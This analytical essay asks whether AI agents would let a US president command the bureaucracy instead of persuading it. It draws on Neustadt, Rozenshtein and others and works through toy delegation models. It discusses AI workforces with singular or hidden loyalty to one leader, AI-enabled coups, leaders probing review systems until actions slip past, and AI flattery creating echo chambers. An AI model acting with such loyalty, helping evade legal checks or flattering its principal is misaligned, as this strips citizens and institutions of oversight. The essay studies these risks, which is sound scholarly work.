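# Would AI Subordinates Turn a President's Persuasion into Command?

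## Persuasion, command and what an AI subordinate is

US presidents govern partly by giving orders that other people carry out. Suppose a president orders the Department of Agriculture to close half of its local offices by the end of the year, and the staff who run those offices think the plan is unwise. They cannot veto it, but someone has to choose the offices, end the leases, move the files and write to the farmers, and at each step that person can ask for clarification, find a legal difficulty, work slowly or call a senator. In the best-known account of this situation, the political scientist Richard Neustadt argued that the president has to persuade these people because they have interests and powers of their own. Artificial intelligence could provide a different kind of subordinate, software that could choose the offices and send the letters and that has no career to protect. The question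 is whether a president with such subordinates would still have to persuade them or could simply command them.

### Neustadt's argument

Neustadt worked in Harry Truman's administration before he became an academic. According to a Middlebury College account, when he read the scholarly literature on the presidency in order to teach it, he found little that matched what he had seen. Scholars described the office through its formal powers in the Constitution and in statute. His own book, *Presidential power, the politics of leadership* (1960), was about the difference between having powers and getting results.

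Neustadt observed that the president has plenty of powers. Everyone in Washington needs his signature, his nominations or his budget, which makes him "an invaluable clerk", a phrase the study guide SuperSummary quotes from the first chapter. But needing the president does not mean doing what he wants, and Neustadt concluded that "clerkship is no guarantee of leadership". He attributed this to the structure of American government. In his view, the Constitutional Convention of 1787 created "separated institutions sharing powers", not the separated powers that textbooks described. The veto gives the president a part in making laws, and Congress has a part in administering them because it grants authority and money. The states, the press, private institutions and allied governments also share power.

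Institutions that share powers need one another, and that need gives rise to the kind of persuasion Neustadt described. He meant mainly bargaining, as an essay at History News Network stresses, rather than appeals to reason, duty or loyalty. A president succeeds when he convinces other people that they have their own reasons to do what the White House wants. To do this, he draws on the bargaining advantages of his office, his reputation among Washington professionals for using them, and his standing with the public.

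The most famous illustration is Truman's prediction about his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, which Mayer (2001) quotes in *With the Stroke of a Pen*, a study of executive orders: "He'll sit here, and he'll say 'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen." Truman added that it would not be a bit like the Army, and that poor Ike would find it very frustrating. In 1958 an Eisenhower aide told Neustadt that the president still reacted with "shocked surprise" when he learned that a decision had not been carried out or had been carried out wrongly.

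Neustadt's evidence for this was narrow. Greenstein, a fellow scholar of the presidency, pointed out that Neustadt thought the modern office so different from the old one that only three presidents could serve as evidence, and that he took his case studies from two of them, Truman and Eisenhower. Neustadt knew Truman's administration from the inside and Eisenhower's mostly from the public record.

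### When an order is enough

Neustadt accepted that commands sometimes work, and he called an order that people carry out without further persuasion "self-executing". He examined three: Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War in 1951, Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike, and Eisenhower's dispatch of troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957 to enforce the desegregation of a high school. Five conditions held in each case:

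1. The president had plainly spoken, so that nobody could take the order for an aide's idea.
2. His meaning was clear.
3. The order was public.
4. The people who received it had, in Neustadt's words as Mayer quotes them, "control of everything they need to carry it out".
5. They had "no apparent doubt of his authority to issue it to them".

Most of what a president wants fails at least one of these conditions. Even the first can be hard to settle. During Donald Trump's first term, Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* asked what counts as a military order, and when a president's statement or tweet is one. The fifth depends more on what people believe about the president's authority than on the law. By the time the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize the mills, his secretary of commerce had already seized them, and Mayer notes that owners and workers had both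 at first gone along on the president's word.

The three commands also failed to achieve what the presidents wanted. According to one reader's summary of the book, *Richard Neustadt, Presidential Power* (2010), the sacking of MacArthur forced Truman's administration to make clear that it would not try to conquer North Korea, so China lost a reason to settle quickly. The steel seizure only postponed the strike and the price rise. In Little Rock, school integration did not last into the following year. Neustadt called command a "painful last resort", a sign that softer methods had failed. Perfectly obedient AI subordinates could have delivered MacArthur's dismissal letter, but Truman's difficulty would still have been the Chinese government.

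Later scholars thought Neustadt had underestimated the importance of orders. Mayer objected that statutes, like orders, do not carry themselves out, yet nobody concludes that legislation is unimportant. He added that officials routinely do much of what a president asks without a bargain or a command. Howell (2003), in *Power without Persuasion*, went further, arguing that a president who acts by executive order moves first and alone, and that the order stands unless Congress or the courts undo it. Congress usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to do so. Howell counted 10,203 executive orders between 1920 and 1998. He also argued that presidential power had grown steadily for a century, which is hard to explain if it depends on each president's bargaining skill.

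The objection is strong, but it applies less to the president's own subordinates than to Congress and the courts. Bill Clinton met opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff when he threatened to lift the ban on gay people in the military by his own authority, and Howell granted that officials who vehemently disagree with a president "can set up roadblocks".

Kennedy (2014), in *"Do This! Do That!" and Nothing Will Happen*, traced executive orders through ten agencies and found that the agencies did not always implement them. His London School of Economics article, *Executive orders are not always effective and presidential attempts to gain control* (2014), reported that an agency was much more likely to act if the president named it in the order, asked for a formal rule, and had an ideological ally at its head. The first two conditions look much like Neustadt's demand for clarity. Kennedy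 and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing Executive Orders in the Administrative State*, studied whether agencies issued a final rule in response to 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. Agencies with more legal insulation from the president responded less when the White House had drafted the order without them. An agency may fail to issue a rule because of overwork as easily as resistance, so these figures do not measure defiance. They do show that officials still have to act after the president signs an order.

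### Outside and inside

A president must persuade people inside the executive branch who formally work for the president, including cabinet secretaries, bureau chiefs, civil servants and soldiers. The president must also persuade people outside it who do not, including members of Congress, governors, foreign allies, business and labor leaders, and the public.

Neustadt's claim about the outsiders is close to common sense, but his claim about the insiders was more surprising. He thought that few people had taken it in, according to the same reader's notes on his third chapter. An agency head has to consider not only the president but also the congressional committees that fund the agency, the groups it serves, its staff and his own future. One odd consequence, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Neustadt*, is that a president may have more influence over Congress than over his own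 agencies, because members of Congress need more from him.

Executive branch employees matter most as a check on a president when outside checks fail. Maurer (2025) considers a president who cares nothing for his legacy or for norms, does not fear an election or impeachment, and is free from criminal accountability. Maurer argues that few of the usual checks would restrain such a president, which leaves the executive branch and the people it employs.

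The claim about AI concerns this inside group. If software replaced every employee of the Department of Agriculture, the appropriations committees could still forbid the department to spend money on closing offices, and a governor could still sue. The software might change what happens between the president's signature and the last cancelled lease. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) uses Truman's remark to argue that the real limit on presidential control at that stage has always been practical rather than constitutional. He is one of several scholars who think AI could remove that limit.

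### What an AI subordinate is

An implementer is anyone, human or machine, who must act before a leader's order takes effect, such as the secretary of agriculture or the clerk who cancels a lease. An independent stake is something an implementer can gain or lose apart from the leader's wishes, such as a career, a reputation, legal liability or a moral commitment. Bargaining power is an implementer's ability to win changes to an order because they can delay, alter, expose or refuse it. Implementers often have both, but they can have one without the other. A lease clerk may hate the closures and have no way to affect them, while a department lawyer who doesn't care about rural offices may be able to delay everything for a month. Officials have at least five sources of bargaining power: their expertise, their discretion, the time they can take, the information they can pass on, and the threat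 to resign.

Economists and lawyers call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who performs it the agent, so every official is in this sense an agent of the president. The term "AI agent" is narrower and means an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools, on a person's instructions. In conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein described such agents as systems "that can actually take action", for now by operating a computer (Goldsmith and Rozenshtein, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). A system that logs in to the property database, selects which offices to close, files the notices and writes to the farmers is an AI agent, but a chatbot that only advises the secretary on which offices to close is not.

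Such a system would have discretion, meaning room to choose how, when or whether to apply a rule or order. The president said "half" but not which half. An official fills that gap using their own judgment, while an AI agent's choice depends on its training, its standing instructions and whoever wrote them.

An AI agent's fidelity to instructions is easy to confuse with whose instructions it ranks highest. Fidelity is how closely an agent does what it was told and no more. An agent with poor fidelity might mark offices as closed in the database while their doors stayed open, or cut off the remaining offices' telephone lines to save money without being asked. An agent could follow the secretary's instructions to the letter and treat the president's only as context. An entire AI workforce that obeyed one leader, rather than an office, an institution or the law, would show singular loyalty. The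 opposite design is law-following AI, which refuses to break a defined set of laws even when its principal orders it to. If a statute required the department to consult local farmers before closing an office, the agent would stop until somebody had consulted them.

In the last edition of his book, *Presidential power and the modern presidents* (1990), Neustadt wrote that feelings of loyalty and perceptions of legitimacy counted for more than he had once believed. Mayer reports that Neustadt considered loyalty an especially dangerous source of power because it could lead to another Watergate. He was thinking of human aides, who can also lose their nerve.

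### Four premises

The claim that AI subordinates would turn persuasion into command needs four things to be true.

1. AI agents can do the work. They must be able to do what implementers now do, well enough that a president can dispense with the people. Closing offices is mostly paperwork, which suits software. Eisenhower needed soldiers on the streets of Little Rock.
2. AI agents have no independent stake. They have no pension, no professional license and no name to clear at a later hearing, so an order does not set their interests against the president's.
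3. AI agents do as they are told, and it is the president who does the telling. This takes both fidelity and a ranking of instructions that puts the president on top.
4. No other person with a stake stands between the order and the act. Somebody supplies the AI agents, sets them up, gives them passwords and authorizes payments. If any of those people can stall or refuse, the president has to bargain with them instead.

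An AI agent with no personal stake could still fail to obey, and the president would then have nothing to bargain with. An official who wants a promotion or fears dismissal gives a president that leverage, and much of Neustadt's book is advice on how to use it. If an AI agent misread the closure order, or refused it because its developers had trained it to refuse, the president could not promote it or appeal to its pride. He would have to find whoever could change its instructions and persuade that person.

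## The argument that AI agents would make presidential orders carry themselves out, and the replies

Rozenshtein learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern when he was a junior lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division. Decisions came from many separate offices, information stayed in whichever office had it, and civil servants had great autonomy, mostly because nobody can supervise millions of people. In his October 2025 lecture, he described five ways in which AI could enlarge the presidency. Four would extend what a president can do, for example in an emergency or in enforcing the law. The fifth, the one that bears on Neustadt, would tighten the president's control over the people who act in his name.

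### A model of the president's preferences

Lawyers usually discuss that control as a question of who can fire whom. Under the unitary executive theory, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to direct and dismiss anyone who uses it. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect members of some regulatory commissions from dismissal, although it exempted the Federal Reserve, as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama noted in a 2026 essay for The UnPopulist. Rozenshtein, who had expected such a ruling, agreed that it would matter but thought the president's real control would stay limited. A president who can fire any agency head still cannot follow what nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies are doing. Employees can delay or misread a directive, and many simply don't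 know what the president wants.

The remedy he foresees begins with using a model to search employees' messages for signs of dissent. The government could do this because it manages its email and workplace software centrally and employees have little legal privacy in either. The administration had already used a model to sort employees' replies to a mass email. The White House would also train a model, which Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT", on the president's speeches, orders, policy statements and social media posts, giving more weight to recent ones. Agencies would then use it to check every memo, agenda and recommendation against the president's priorities.

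The model described so far does only what a very large White House staff could do, but Rozenshtein thinks it could also work out the president's views on matters he had never considered. Even the most diligent president can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, and mid-level officials settle the rest. The model could compare a rule on wetlands permits with the president's energy policy, or guidance on organic food labels with his farm priorities, and infer the view he would probably have held. To keep the model from drifting away from his views, an aide would regularly show him a sample of its decisions and feed his reactions back into it. An abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop describes the outcome as an executive branch that "thinks with the President's mind".

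In his conversation with Goldsmith, Rozenshtein distinguished two uses of such a model. It could serve as an oracle that officials must consult before adopting a policy. The lease clerk would keep her job but have less room to act on her own opinions. Or the model could make the decisions itself. Rozenshtein guessed that individual determinations, such as those on Social Security claims and import fees, make up 99 percent of the executive branch's actions by number. A model that scored every asylum application would not be hard to build, he said, and the White House could set it to grant none. In that case, nobody with an independent stake would handle the applications.

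He argues that the model would only have to represent the president better than officials do now, by enough to justify switching. He does not claim it would do so perfectly. He told Goldsmith that for people who study executive power, even a 10 percent more powerful president would be a very big deal.

### Agents with no reason to refuse

Rozenshtein's lecture is mostly about how millions of subordinates could learn what the president wants. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), a later article, is more concerned with whether they would obey. It lists what leads human subordinates to resist. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge those who obeyed an illegal order, and people bring political, moral and social commitments to work. AI agents would by default face none of these incentives and might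 be "perfectly obedient to their principal", so the president would command a coordinated workforce instead of the fragmented one he now oversees.

This is an argument from incentives, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their wider claim, that AI will strengthen the executive against Congress and the courts, a hypothesis. They support it by arguing that one institution can control data centers and the files that make up a trained model much more easily than the skills of millions of workers. They do not say that a stronger executive is bad in itself, and they disagree among themselves about how large a part AI should play in government. Most of the article is a list of research questions, including when the friction of human decision-making is essential to liberty.

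Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, takes the argument to its extreme. Even dictators have depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power around a society. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed one leader, that dependence would end. Forethought considers such loyalty to one leader especially dangerous in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions, and treats AI systems with hidden loyalties as a separate danger. Rozenshtein thinks today's tools, or those of the next few years, are enough for his argument, whereas Forethought is writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and public administration.

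The two accounts also differ on what would happen if nobody intervened. O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimize government AI for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. Forethought does not expect slavish loyalty by default, because AI systems in government and the military would attract scrutiny and pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. It worries that leaders would resist that pressure and succeed. In one of its scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with minimal legal checks. The press protests and officials resign, but the courts let him go ahead.

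That president still had to use persuasion to get past the press, his own officials and the judges, any of whom might have stopped him. But he had to do it only once, when he installed the system, while Neustadt's presidents had to bargain again over each order.

### Neustadt's five conditions, applied to AI agents

AI agents would meet Neustadt's conditions for a self-executing order very unevenly.

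One of Neustadt's conditions is that the president must have plainly spoken. An instruction to close half the farm offices would meet it if the president entered the instruction into a system himself, but a generated opinion about organic labels would not. Neustadt wanted to exclude orders that people could mistake for an aide's idea, and a model that works out what the president would probably think is doing an aide's job. The president would not know about the opinion, and an official who asked would have to be told so.

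Clarity is also hard to achieve. Goldsmith raised the case of a boat that American forces attacked in September 2025 and then struck again. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it if it caused him no bad publicity, but conceded that no human or AI system was guaranteed to predict this correctly. He also thinks AI has least to add in prominent cases like this one, where people close to the president are already trying to work out what he wants. In a case that nobody is watching, an AI agent can quickly settle an ambiguity by choosing one reading of the order, but the order itself is still unclear.

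The requirement that an order be public probably mattered because publicity made disobedience visible and risky. An AI agent has no reputation to lose, so a secret order would work on it as well as a public one. But officials who had to clear their memos with a model would feel less pressure from its private rulings than the Army felt from Truman's public dismissal of MacArthur.

The condition AI agents meet best is control of everything needed to carry out an order, as long as the work is paperwork. Rozenshtein argues that the executive branch largely runs on memos, emails and meetings, all of which software can handle. But agents cannot yet patrol a street, and he expects courts to insist that a human represent the United States. Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent to build a system of such agents within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepted this for an all-embracing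 system, but not for separate tasks such as scoring applications.

Whoever writes an AI agent's standing instructions decides whether it can doubt the president's authority. An agent told to treat the president's word as sufficient would have seized the steel mills, as Truman's commerce secretary did, while one trained to check the law might have stopped. Forethought describes a military system whose makers train it to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some circumstances, that system carries out illegal orders.

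So an explicit order that needs only paperwork would nearly carry itself out if it were sent to agents that rank the president first. In the agencies Neustadt knew, the same order could stall at every desk. But the most original part of Rozenshtein's proposal, which concerns opinions the president never held, fails at the outset.

### Whose guess the system would carry out

The most damaging reply follows from that failure. If the president has no view on most questions, a system meant to enforce his view must enforce something else on those questions. Bernstein and Rodríguez (2023), in *The Diffuse Executive*, interviewed 39 current and former administrators from 11 agencies, including political appointees and career staff. The administrators usually understood the president's broad values but rarely knew his preference on a specific policy, and they agreed that he probably had none on many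 of the decisions his administration made. His priorities often took shape while agencies were making policy. Appointees arrived with their own projects, and pressure to act also came from Congress, lawsuits, career staff and the people the rules affected.

The one big exception was the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, where the White House closely directed the writing of the rules. Even there, its staff mostly set the schedule and tested whether each choice would survive in court. No interviewee told Bernstein and Rodríguez of a specific policy option that the White House had imposed. The evidence is limited to 39 people's accounts of their own work, and all the interviews took place before Trump's second term, in which the White House has tried to control agencies much more tightly. But wanting more control does not give a president an opinion on specific matters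 such as wetlands permits.

Rozenshtein replies that human staff also guess at what the president wants. A chief of staff already spends much of the day checking whether the administration reflects the president's wishes, and he proposes giving that job to a machine, with sampling to keep it accurate. But if the president reviewed ten randomly chosen decisions every day, he would see 3,650 in a year, enough to estimate how often he disagrees with the system overall to within about two percentage points. Across 400 agencies, that is about nine decisions each, far too few to reveal that the system has misjudged his views on food labels. And if he has never thought about food labels, his reaction will depend a good deal on how the aide describes the case.

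Power would therefore pass to the people who choose the training material, draw the sample and present it. They would have their own careers and opinions, and they would have bargaining power because the president could not check most of their work. Goldsmith suggested that a sensible president might prefer a model trained on a trusted secretary of defense, or several models at different levels. Rozenshtein agreed and thought this would still strengthen presidential control. It might, but a cabinet secretary who shapes a whole department's model is the kind of person Neustadt's presidents had to bargain with.

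*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) avoids the guessing by sending information up to the president instead. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, thinks the greater power lies there, in a single model in the Oval Office that would advise the president personally. Its central interface would draw on separate agents, perhaps one for each department, which work with classified and unclassified data. The president really would make the decisions, but only as many as his time allows, so this design lacks the reach that made Rozenshtein's proposal striking.

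It also raises the possibility that the president will adopt whatever the model recommends. DiNapoli asks whether the Constitution requires a president to exercise independent judgment. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has long held that some acts, such as deciding whether to approve a bill, belong to the president alone. If a president signed whatever the model advised, the model's builders would have more influence over him than any official could have.

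### Whether closer control is a loss

Another reply is that AI would turn persuasion into command and that this would be a good thing, because voters elect the president and not the lease clerk. On this view, an official who stalls a lawful order is obstructing the voters. Elena Kagan argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001), written before she joined the Supreme Court, that presidential control of agencies promotes accountability. The Court has since reasoned similarly, stressing that the president and vice president are the only officials the entire nation elects. An article in the Daily Journal that favors a stronger legislative counterweight still concedes that independent agencies escape ordinary electoral review.

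Officials sometimes exceed their powers. Fukuyama's defense of the civil service, *In Defense of the deep state* (2023), gives the example of Michael and Chantell Sackett, who bought a plot in Idaho to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered them to stop, claiming that the land contained protected wetlands, although several lots separated it from the nearest body of water. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had defined its authority too broadly. Fukuyama argues that existing checks worked, since courts corrected the overreach in three of his four examples. A defender of presidential control could answer that the Sacketts' case went to the Supreme Court twice, and that a president with obedient agents could have ended it in a day.

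Goldsmith pressed the same point on Rozenshtein, asking why the result should be called dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI follows the law. Rozenshtein replied that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI follows the law, and that people who welcome the power should imagine the other party's president using it. He also offered a different idea of democracy, in which the balance among the president, Congress and the bureaucracy expresses the public's will. He admitted that the dispute depends ultimately on what one thinks of the unitary executive.

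Bernstein and Rodríguez address that deeper disagreement by asking how the threat of election can discipline a second-term president, who cannot run again. They also argue that agencies answer to the public outside elections, through constant dealings with the people their rules affect. If every decision had to match the president's preferences, a farmer who persuaded a local official that an office should stay open would have achieved nothing.

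The case for responsiveness is strong when a president campaigned on closing offices, the law allows it and officials delay. It is much weaker when a model generates an opinion and attributes it to the president. If he had no view on organic labels, voters did not elect him for the view a model later attributed to him. The election gives the model's output no more authority than it gives a career official's guess, and the official at least has to explain that guess to the people affected.

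### Whether a president could redirect the machines

Presidents have long complained that they cannot get rid of bureaucrats. According to the headline of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), AI makes this problem worse. By April 2026, federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial. The agencies labeled 445 of them high-impact because the output can influence a decision that seriously affects someone, legally or otherwise. Three departments, Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security, reported 384 of the 445.

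The worry is reasonable because a new president can replace the secretary of agriculture on the first day, but a scoring rule inside a benefits system stays in effect until somebody finds, understands and changes it. Doing this for thousands of systems across the agencies could take years, and the staff who understood the old rules may have left. Contracts can also limit changes because, as Forethought notes, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself.

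Rozenshtein thinks automation would make redirection easier. One president could set the asylum model to refuse everyone, and the next could set it to approve nearly everyone without retraining thousands of officers. He also notes that a company cannot stop the government from using a model it has released openly, as Meta did with Llama. Both sides can be right, because they have different systems in mind. The inventory's 3,611 uses are separate projects that agencies reported individually, which is closer to what the Examiner describes. A central model of the president's preferences would be easier to change, though an incoming president would have campaign speeches but no executive orders to train it on.

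A president who wanted command would therefore first have to bring the existing systems under one authority. The agency heads who bought them, the contractors who run them and the committees that fund them would all have bargaining power while he tried.

### What obedience costs the president

The remaining reply concerns the president's own interests. Officials inform leaders as well as carry out their orders, a point Fukuyama takes from Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions and rejected the idea that authority simply runs from the top down. Subordinates often know more than their superiors, so in practice they end up instructing them. Fukuyama adds Friedrich Hayek's argument that most useful knowledge in a society is local. He finds the same principle in the American military's "mission orders", in which commanders set the objective and junior officers in contact with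 the enemy decide how to reach it.

In his essay for The UnPopulist, Fukuyama blamed a failure of this kind on the sidelining of regional experts. He wrote that nobody was left to tell Trump that the Strait of Hormuz might close if he bombed Iran on a large scale. That is a critic's reading, and a president can hear a warning and ignore it. CDDRL's *Rethinking Bureaucracy* (2025) summarizes a Stanford seminar at which Fukuyama argued that agencies perform badly with too much autonomy as well as with too little.

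When Goldsmith asked what would happen to what agencies learn by discussing issues with each other, Rozenshtein said he did not know whether the executive branch needs such discussion. He added that people have repeatedly been wrong to think some human ability was beyond machine learning. AI agents that read every file in a department might well know more than the secretary does, and DiNapoli's design could include an agent assigned only to argue against the president's plans. If the only problem were that leaders lack information, better software might solve it.

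But someone also has to tell the president what he does not want to hear. A model trained on his past statements extends what he already believes, so it is poorly suited to giving him reasons to change his mind. DiNapoli warns that AI systems' tendency to flatter their users could create an echo chamber at the top of government. A president who tired of a critical agent could switch it off with one instruction, whereas dismissing an experienced diplomat attracts attention and leaves the diplomat free to talk.

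A county official in the Department of Agriculture might know that farmers from three counties go to one of the offices on the closure list after a flood. She can mention this before the lease ends, even if no one asks. An AI agent ordered to cancel half the leases would bring it up only if someone had recorded the fact and told the agent to look for reasons to stop.

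## Formal models of an official who bargains and an agent that does not

The county official knows where farmers go after a flood and the president does not, and she may also want more offices open than he does. Political scientists have modeled this combination of better knowledge and different goals for decades, usually with Congress as the one delegating. In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) asked when legislators should settle policy themselves and when they should leave it to an agency that knows more but may want something else. Three illustrations apply similar reasoning to a president. Because their numbers are invented, they cannot measure how much power AI agents would give him, but they show which quantities matter.

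### Illustration 1: a better-informed official

Let the outcome of the closure plan be x + w. The policy, x, is how hard the department cuts, and w stands for local conditions, which are equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Only the official sees w. The president wants the outcome to be 0 and the official wants it to be c, a positive number that measures how far apart they are. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and the preferred one. Gailmard and Patty (2007) add policy and hidden conditions together in the same way in *Slackers and Zealots*.

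A president who gives an order without knowing w can do no better than x = 0. The outcome is then w, and his average loss is the average of w² over that range, which is 1/3. If he delegates, the official sets x = c − w, which cancels out the local conditions and produces exactly c, so his loss is c². He should therefore delegate when c² is less than 1/3, or when c is below about 0.58. If c is 0.3, his loss from delegating is 0.09, about a quarter of his average loss from an order given without knowing w. If c is 0.7, it is 0.49, and he does better to give the order.

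Now suppose an AI agent can see w and has no preference about the outcome, but makes mistakes, so the outcome is 0 plus a random error with variance s². The president's average loss is then s². The agent does better than a blind order if s is below 0.58, but better than the official only if s is below c, so how accurate it must be depends on whom it replaces. An agent with s = 0.4 would be worse than a like-minded official with c = 0.1 but better than a hostile one with c = 0.5. A president would therefore have the most reason to automate the agencies that disagree with him, even if the software worked better in friendlier ones.

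The assumption that the agent has no preference is doubtful. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, note that an AI system has no self-interest, but its output can depart from its principal's goals because of biased training data or a badly defined objective. If its errors lean in one direction by b, the loss from using it rises to b² + s². With b at 0.25 and s at 0.2, the loss is about 0.10, slightly worse than with the official at 0.3. The president would also know less about this lean than about an official's views, which are often no secret.

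Presidents can also set limits without taking the whole decision away. If the president lets the official choose x only between −(1 − c) and 1 − c, his loss falls from c² to c² − 2c³/3, or from 0.25 to 0.17 for an official at 0.5. But limits have to be enforced. Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* models an official who can step outside them at some loss to herself, and a legislature that can spend resources to investigate before it delegates. A president who could learn w at a loss of less than 0.17 would not need the official's judgment. Software that reads the department's files, roughly as DiNapoli's Oval Office adviser would, might make that possible.

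### Illustration 2: the cost of replacing an official

The official in the first illustration never bargains. She uses her discretion, and the president accepts the result or takes the decision away from her. Neustadt's officials also held out for changes, and how much they could win depended on how easily the president could do without them.

Suppose the manager of a regional office dislikes the closure plan and can stall it. Replacing her would leave the president 30 points worse off, counting the search for a successor, the delay and the embarrassment. She can then hold out for changes that leave him up to 30 points worse off, such as sparing the offices in flood-prone counties. Once an AI agent can do her job and switching to it would leave him only 5 points worse off, including the harm from its mistakes, she can win at most 5 points' worth of changes. She keeps her job, so counts of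 dismissals or newly installed agents would not show that she has lost five-sixths of her bargaining power.

The cost of 5 applies only if the system has already been built. Suppose building it costs 500 and running it costs 5 for each post. Replacing a single manager with an agent then costs 505, far more than the 30 for replacing her with another person, so she keeps her bargaining power. For 200 lease clerks who do the same work, the agent costs 7.50 each. It becomes cheaper than a human replacement once more than 20 people share a task, so clerks in large offices would lose bargaining power before an official whose job is unique. Acting together would also protect the clerks less, because replacing all 200 would cost 1,500 with agents instead of 6,000 with other people.

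Part of the bargaining power the manager loses may pass to the AI's supplier. Standard theory assumes that the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but Wuttke and colleagues argue that governments buying AI depend on outside vendors and standardized tools, and that losing human expertise makes the decision hard to reverse. If changing suppliers would leave the president 25 worse off, the current supplier can hold out for terms worth up to 25, nearly as much as the manager could. But a supplier is more likely to want money than to want offices kept open in flood-prone counties, so its demands would change the president's order less.

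### Illustration 3: an order that passes through 20 hands

Many orders take more than one person to carry out. If 20 people must act and each independently blocks 5 percent of orders, an order gets through with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If AI agents that always comply take over 15 of the jobs, only five people can block the order, and the probability rises to 77 percent. If a single model does all 20 jobs and refuses 5 percent of orders, the probability is 95 percent.

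The first of these calculations has a long history. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander 1989) revisits a paradox in the work of the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, whose model made approval so unlikely that the success of any federal program was a puzzle. One way to resolve it is to drop the assumption that every answer is independent and final. In the chain of 20 people, an average of one person refuses each order. If the White House goes back to each person who refused and gets a fresh answer, with the same 5 percent chance of refusal, the order passes 95 percent of the time. The president then needs about one extra conversation per order, and those conversations are the work Neustadt described.

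If the single model's refusals are partly random, a second request could succeed. If it consistently refuses a certain kind of order, asking again will not help, and the president cannot find a more willing clerk because the same model fills all 20 desks. In that case, out of 100 orders, 95 would meet no resistance and five would be refused at every desk. The model is a better check than 20 people who each object at random if those five orders are the illegal ones, but if they are harmless orders that it misreads, the same mistake occurs at all 20 desks. Whoever can change the model's standing instructions can also reduce the five refusals to zero at every desk at once. Using five different models, one for every four jobs, would lower the share of orders that meet no resistance from 95 to 77 percent, provided that their refusals were unrelated.

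People do not refuse at random either. An average of 5 percent could mean that nobody objects to 90 orders out of 100 and that each person would block any of the other ten half the time. Under that assumption, routine orders always pass, and the figures for contentious ones look very different:

| Who carries out the order | Chance it passes if each person blocks a random 5% | Chance a contentious order passes if each person blocks it half the time |
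|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 36% | about 0% |
| 5 people and 15 agents that always comply | 77% | 3% |
| 1 person and 19 agents that always comply | 95% | 50% |
| One model in all 20 jobs, refusing 5% of orders | 95% | 0% or 100%, depending on what it refuses |

On these numbers, a few people in the right places stop nearly every instruction that many officials would find objectionable, even after software has taken three-quarters of the jobs. Most of the change comes when the last few people are replaced. The 5 percent and 50 percent figures are made up, and researchers have only begun to measure how often people and AI models refuse real instructions.

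### A later government that learns the rules

A leader can also reword an order until it passes review. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a leader who does this under rules that an earlier, well-meaning government wrote to control its AI.

The model has three stages. In the first, a country sets up safeguards that change slowly, such as access controls and procedures for reversing bad decisions. In the second, a government under pressure to save money brings AI into administrative work. The system's judgments are probabilistic, so the government needs thresholds, standard reasons and records to defend them, and each proposed action either passes review or is flagged. Human reviewers can handle only so many doubtful cases, so the rules must become more uniform as the system grows. In the third, a new leader, who may be an autocrat, inherits both the safeguards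 and the AI system.

No set of laws settles every case in advance, so there is a contested area between the clearly lawful and the clearly unlawful. In that area, a leader can draft an action, see whether it gets flagged, revise it and try again. Peterson calls the line between what passes and what gets flagged the "alignment surface". The more stable that line is, the more a leader learns from each attempt.

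Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt has a 2 percent chance of passing review and weakening some check on the leader, and that half of these successes last long enough to matter before a court or legislature reverses them. Each attempt then has a 1 percent chance of lasting success. With ten attempts at each review point, the chance of at least one lasting success is about 10 percent for one review point, 50 percent for seven and 87 percent for 20. Extra review points therefore help the leader in Peterson's model, because one success can be enough, whereas each extra person in the chain of 20 hands makes an order less likely to pass, because the president needs all of them.

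The safeguards change different parts of this calculation. If access controls allow two attempts instead of ten at each of the 20 points, the chance falls from 87 to 33 percent. If courts instead act faster, so that only a quarter of the successes last, it falls from 87 to 63 percent. Peterson also recommends separating the people who review actions from those who carry them out, so that the leader can make less use of a flag.

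Uniform rules also help overseers catch open lawbreaking, so they have two opposite effects. In Peterson's model, an autocrat's chance of success first falls and then rises as the rules become more standardized. With one set of invented values, the chance of success by either route is 60 percent with no standardization, 33 percent at about half of full standardization, and 41 percent at the maximum. If the system covers twice as many decisions, the chance at full standardization is 64 percent, higher than with no standardization. Peterson would treat the two effects separately by keeping the records that let outsiders see what happened and limiting how far insiders can reuse what they learn from review.

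A later democratic government may not undo the damage. Rebuilding a large system is expensive, and each further step reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the government may sensibly stop while the system is still exploitable.

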